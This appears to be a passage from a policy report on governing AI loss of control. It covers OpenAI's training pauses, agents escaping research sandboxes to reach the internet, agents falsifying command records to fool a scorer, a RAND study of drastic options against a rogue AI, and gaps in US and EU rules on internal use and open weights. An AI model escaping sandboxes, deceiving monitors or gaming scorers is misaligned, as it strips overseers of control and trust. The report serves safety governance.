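OpenAI said stopping had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing power used to investigate the July attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic had been moving people to security since early April, including about 150 product engineers, and prioritized this over research where necessary.

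The September pause is the best example of what an operator can do while its models are stopped. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and barred internet access before resuming training.

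OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause lasted 25 days in total, far less than the six months Greenblatt assumes in his main ranking. OpenAI may be less willing to pause than he assumed, or the repairs may have taken only 25 days. A better test would be a problem that engineers couldn't fix quickly, such as strong evidence that a model had been sabotaging safety research. The company would have to check months of work, and might never have clear enough evidence to tell when it was safe to continue.

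### Stopping an AI that has spread

A company that loses control of a model outside its own data centres has fewer options for stopping it. If people know where the model is running, they can ask the owner of the machines to shut it down, or they can cut the power. If the model has spread widely, or nobody can find it, stopping it would take much more drastic measures.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might still shield the computers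 inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war, and people would lose electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect, and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But the internet has more than a thousand exchange points, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic could take other routes. Vermeer thinks a capable AI might find ways to communicate that ordinary users could not. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from each infected machine without the internet to coordinate the work.

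The remaining option is to fight the AI with other programs, which would either use up the computers it needed or find and delete it. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising, though highly speculative. These programs could use whole data centres while the rogue AI searched for spare machines, which is Greenblatt's argument about compute applied to defence. But if people restricted the programs enough to control them, they might be too weak to win, and with more freedom they might become a second rogue AI.

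Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so prevention matters most. But the study covers only the extreme case of an AI that is spreading worldwide, can survive without people to maintain its machines, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It does not cover a case like sixty copies running on rented chips. An equally capable AI inside a developer might also prevent staff from switching it off, so comparing the study's scenario with OpenAI's 11-day pause exaggerates the advantage of having the AI in a known data centre.

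Governments could improve their chances by preparing. Vermeer expects that countries that had already agreed on a plan would have better options than one country acting alone. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also argues for setting up emergency procedures in advance.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their key needs was to identify whose AI was responsible. That might be impossible if the attack came from an open-weight model running on someone's private machines.

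## Which laws and company rules cover each place

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities shortly before they release it. If staff and internal agents have already used the model for months, the test comes too late to prevent harm from that use. A law that applies only at release will therefore miss much of the danger inside the company. Just before release is still the obvious time to check an open-weight model, because nobody can make the weights private again afterwards.

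METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why testing before release isn't enough. Such testing suits a product like a car, which mostly endangers people once customers have it. A powerful AI can endanger the public earlier, because somebody may steal the weights, an employee may secretly misuse the model, or a misaligned agent may sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems.

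A company can end the risk from internal use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still thought tests before release were probably necessary.

### Proposals for governing internal use

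Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published a fuller plan in April 2025. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies test for scheming before they use a model internally, and decide who may use it and for what. A technical team would monitor that use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. Before internal use began, the company would also describe the model's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies. It would plan with the government for emergencies, and in exchange the government might offer it energy and better security.

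Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves, because an AI that speeds up research is worth more if competitors don't have it. If they are right, laws that apply once a model is released will cover fewer and fewer of the most capable models.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) makes four less demanding recommendations, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts. Its contributors include researchers at Western institutions and at Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China. The paper recommends that by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research, its staff still understand how the company trains and tests its models and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its chips.

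They define "most" as the point at which a company's productivity would suffer more from losing its agents than from laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. OpenAI may be close, since the median respondent in its staff survey would give up 40% of headcount to keep the agents.

A company should meet the other two recommendations before agents can rapidly bring AI to a catastrophic level, for instance within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. It should quickly tell its government about new catastrophic risks, including those from internal models, and its security should stop insiders, well-funded hackers and its own AIs from taking the weights. Clymer and colleagues aren't sure AI will ever reach this level. But they say most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company that waited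 for clear signs would probably start too late.

### The main rules

The table shows the rules as of 1 December 2026. The European Union's AI Act comes with a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical in places because New York amended its law to match California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The White House accord is a set of promises by companies, and the FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress.

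| Rule | What triggers a duty | Does internal use count? | What reaches open-weight developers | Who checks | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Putting a general-purpose model on the market or a system into service; more duties if the model poses "systemic risk" | Probably, but nobody has tested this | Less paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, largely from developers' own documents | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
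| California SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Yes, for large developers | A public report at release; risk assessments only from large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no independent way to verify them | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Yes, for large developers | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, where large developers must register | From January 2027 |
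| White House accord | A company's signature | It covers training and deployment | Only companies that signed, such as Meta | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board | Signed in September 2026, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes; the Commerce Secretary could suspend it | Developers above the compute limit | Independent auditors and the Commerce Department | No |

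If each accelerator does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 would pass the limit of 10²⁶ operations after 29 days of training.

The New York and California laws are binding, but neither requires an outside audit. New York dropped that requirement from an earlier draft, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to use any.

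The companies that signed the accord promised an outside audit, but the accord isn't binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways, as several had done that year. The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

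The FRONTIER Act would require audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". No other rule in the table gives American officials this power. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, is rewriting it to add audits of AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that by December her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

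Federal officials have tried to weaken state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts has been a statute. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws.

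### How internal use can escape a law

Before examining an AI research agent, a European regulator would have to show that the AI Act applies to it. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which seems to include internal agents. But it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and a company might argue that designing its next model is research.

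Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think this argument should fail because the research serves a commercial product. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, gives the arguments on both sides and leaves the question open.

Even if the Act applies, European regulators learn less about internal models than about public ones. A company must give them a detailed report on a model only when it puts that model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal model, regulators mostly receive reports of serious incidents and a high-level description of the company's safety process.

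California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so on this schedule the state could have received two summaries before the release.

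The summaries may reveal little. A large developer must review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define that word. The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to report. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools daily in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. The state receives no underlying data, so it can't check.

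New York gives its regulator slightly more control than California does. A developer in California can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the state, while in New York the regulator must agree. New York also requires large developers to register every two years, so the regulator learns which companies to watch but not which models they are running.

A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and weights. But officials would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about, and there might be no outward sign of a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

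California's lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they dropped the requirement that companies publish assessments of their internal models, so companies only have to give the state confidential summaries. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By outside estimates, OpenAI spent at least four times the new maximum on computing power to investigate the July attack.

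### An escape that might not count as an incident

Both state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition leaves out some of the events that people in this debate fear most. Unauthorised copying of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, so an AI that copied its weights to rented hardware would not count on either ground if nobody was hurt. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident.

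The escape could still count as a reportable incident if the AI had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly made a catastrophe more likely. But an AI that escaped through an unguarded connection might not need to deceive anyone. If a foreign spy stole a model's weights, that would not seem to count either until someone was hurt, so the developer would not have to report the theft until it was too late to get the weights back.

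It is also unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count. Nobody has reported that it injured anyone. OpenAI's agents did falsify records of their commands, but apparently to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that was deception against the developer. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway.

If the attack did count, the two states would measure the reporting deadline from different points. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, so if OpenAI discovered this one on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026) allows 72 hours from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Under that law, which wasn't yet in force, the report would have been due by 23 July at the latest, and possibly earlier, because some staff had known for weeks that agents were reaching the internet.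 In a case like this, when the company should have understood the problem could matter more than how many days it had to report it.

The EU's Code is broader here because companies that sign it must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if the model involved never reaches the public. Both state laws also let members of the public report incidents, so a victim can file a report without waiting for the developer, but only if they know that a frontier model was responsible.

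### What reaches open-weight developers

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets others use, modify or copy it, so publishing the weights counts. The developer must then publish a report, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. But the law doesn't require anyone's permission, so a company could report that its model was dangerous and release it the same day, as long as the release was consistent with its own safety framework.

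The law can do much less after a model's weights are released. Its security provisions cover only unreleased weights. Developers must still report incidents that involve their models, but the deadline runs from when they discover an incident, and they may never hear about one on somebody else's machine. A person who downloads a model and removes its refusals probably has no duties, because fine-tuning takes too little compute to trigger any.

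The law lets a developer ignore the risk from dangerous information that the public can already find, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". The developer therefore can't excuse a release by pointing out that a competitor's open model gives the same answers. This rule avoids the weakness of judging each release only against the previous one.

The thresholds leave larger gaps. A start-up that trains a model above the compute limit but has revenue below $500 million must publish only basic information, such as the model's languages and intended uses. The law requires nothing from developers whose models are below the compute limit. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that requirement every year. In two years it would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the legal limit.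 California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that the state might later need another law to cover smaller companies or models behind the frontier.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This could end public access to a hosted model, but with an open-weight model it would stop the developer from distributing more copies without removing the ones people already had.

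Some American proposals have a similar difficulty. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Crowell & Moring describe, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. No developer can shut down copies of a model that strangers have downloaded. The law would effectively ban the release of open-weight models if those copies count as the developer's systems, and would not cover the copies otherwise. Senator Mark Warner has proposed banning software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Developers could still release weights under this ban, but it would be hard to enforce on private machines.

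### From self-copying to self-improvement

Companies also have their own rules, which usually list AI abilities that would require stronger safeguards. The earliest versions emphasized autonomous replication, while later versions put more weight on the ability to automate AI research.

| Company | Early version | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: early signs that a model could replicate by itself would trigger stronger safeguards | October 2024: general autonomy became a checkpoint that called for more testing, and automating an entry-level researcher's work became a threshold |
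| OpenAI | December 2023: one category, "model autonomy", covered both replication and AI research | April 2025: "AI self-improvement" became one of three main categories, and replication moved to a list for further study |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: separate thresholds for running copies on rented hardware and for automating AI research | February 2025: the replication threshold disappeared; September 2025: safety reviews extended to large-scale internal use of models that could automate research |

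The emphasis on research has lasted. Pistillo's May 2026 revision lists thresholds for automated AI research in several leading companies' policies. In late 2025, Anthropic said it was plausible that models with very good scaffolding were not far from automating the work of its entry-level researchers.

This change fits the view that the greater danger is inside the developer. Companies still guard against escape, because a model that reaches a research threshold usually needs better protection for its weights too. But the models' rapid improvement in Palisade's replication tests makes it harder to justify leaving replication for later, even though the servers in those tests were easy targets.

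Compliance with company rules used to be entirely voluntary. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids them to make misleading statements about doing so. Developers still choose what to promise, and they can weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### A few companies or many countries

Inspectors would need to visit only a handful of companies to examine the most capable internal models. The United States could, on its own, require the American companies to give inspectors access. Finding a rogue deployment at one company would help even if another company refused inspection.

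Limits on open weights need much wider agreement, because a single developer can supply the whole world. Suppose ten countries have developers that could release a dangerous model, and each country has a 90% chance of agreeing to a limit and enforcing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Countries would also have very little time to negotiate, because open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months. Even SB 53, one state's law about publishing information, took almost a year to go from proposal to taking effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect more than a year later. If countries start negotiating only after a closed model shows a dangerous ability, an open model will probably have the same ability before they finish. They would need to agree in advance on which test results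 should stop a release and who would run the tests.

An agreement to hold back model weights can be useful even if some developers refuse to join. If the leading open developers are four months behind the frontier and agree, while the best developer that refuses is nine months behind, everyone gains five months to prepare. But the countries that gain most from open models have the least reason to agree. A government that doesn't want to depend on American companies may regard open weights as its best alternative.

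The United States can restrict chips without such an agreement, since American companies design most of the best ones. Lau and colleagues report that Congress was considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. These measures could slow the training of new open models and limit how many copies people run, but they can't recall existing weights.

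Chip controls can also be slow. The Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company suspected of smuggling chips to China, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its export blacklist until November 2026.

National borders also limit inspections. California can't send inspectors to a company in Beijing, and China is unlikely to admit American officials to its most advanced laboratories. If the most dangerous internal model were in a country that refused inspections, outsiders might have no more control over it than over an open-weight model, and they would know less about it.

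### The costs of inspection and of limits

Every inspector who learns how a company trains its models is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. METR accepts that secrecy can provide some security, but asks companies to disclose how they decide to train larger models, which dangerous abilities they find, and how they control the risks. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must keep the full versions for five years. An investigator could ask for the full versions later, but nobody outside the company has to read them before something goes wrong.

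Rules can also help large companies keep their lead. If an audit cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Lawmakers can protect competition by exempting small companies, as California and New York do for most duties. But this leaves some open-weight developers with almost no duties, even though a small company can publish a model that millions of people download.

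The technology industry mostly objects to different rules in every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging what safety reports cost a few frontier developers.

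Kwon and Casper warn that rules for internal use could also burden legitimate research if they draw the line between use and research badly. That line is hard to draw because the same agent may be doing the company's work while taking part in an experiment on itself. A rule based on what an agent can do, such as start large training runs or change security settings, might cause less trouble than one based on whether its work counts as research.

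Limits on open release harm research and competition, and that harm is hardest to justify if only one country imposes them. Its researchers and companies would be worse off, while criminals could still download a model from somewhere else.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that spreading AI more widely can strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power, but they recommend caution once models can rapidly improve to a catastrophic level, until society has shown that it can withstand an attack. That condition could keep models private indefinitely, because it is hard to prove that a society is ready for an attack that hasn't happened. A fixed delay, tied to specific work such as repairing known software flaws, would hinder researchers less, but it would help only if other developers with equally capable models waited too.
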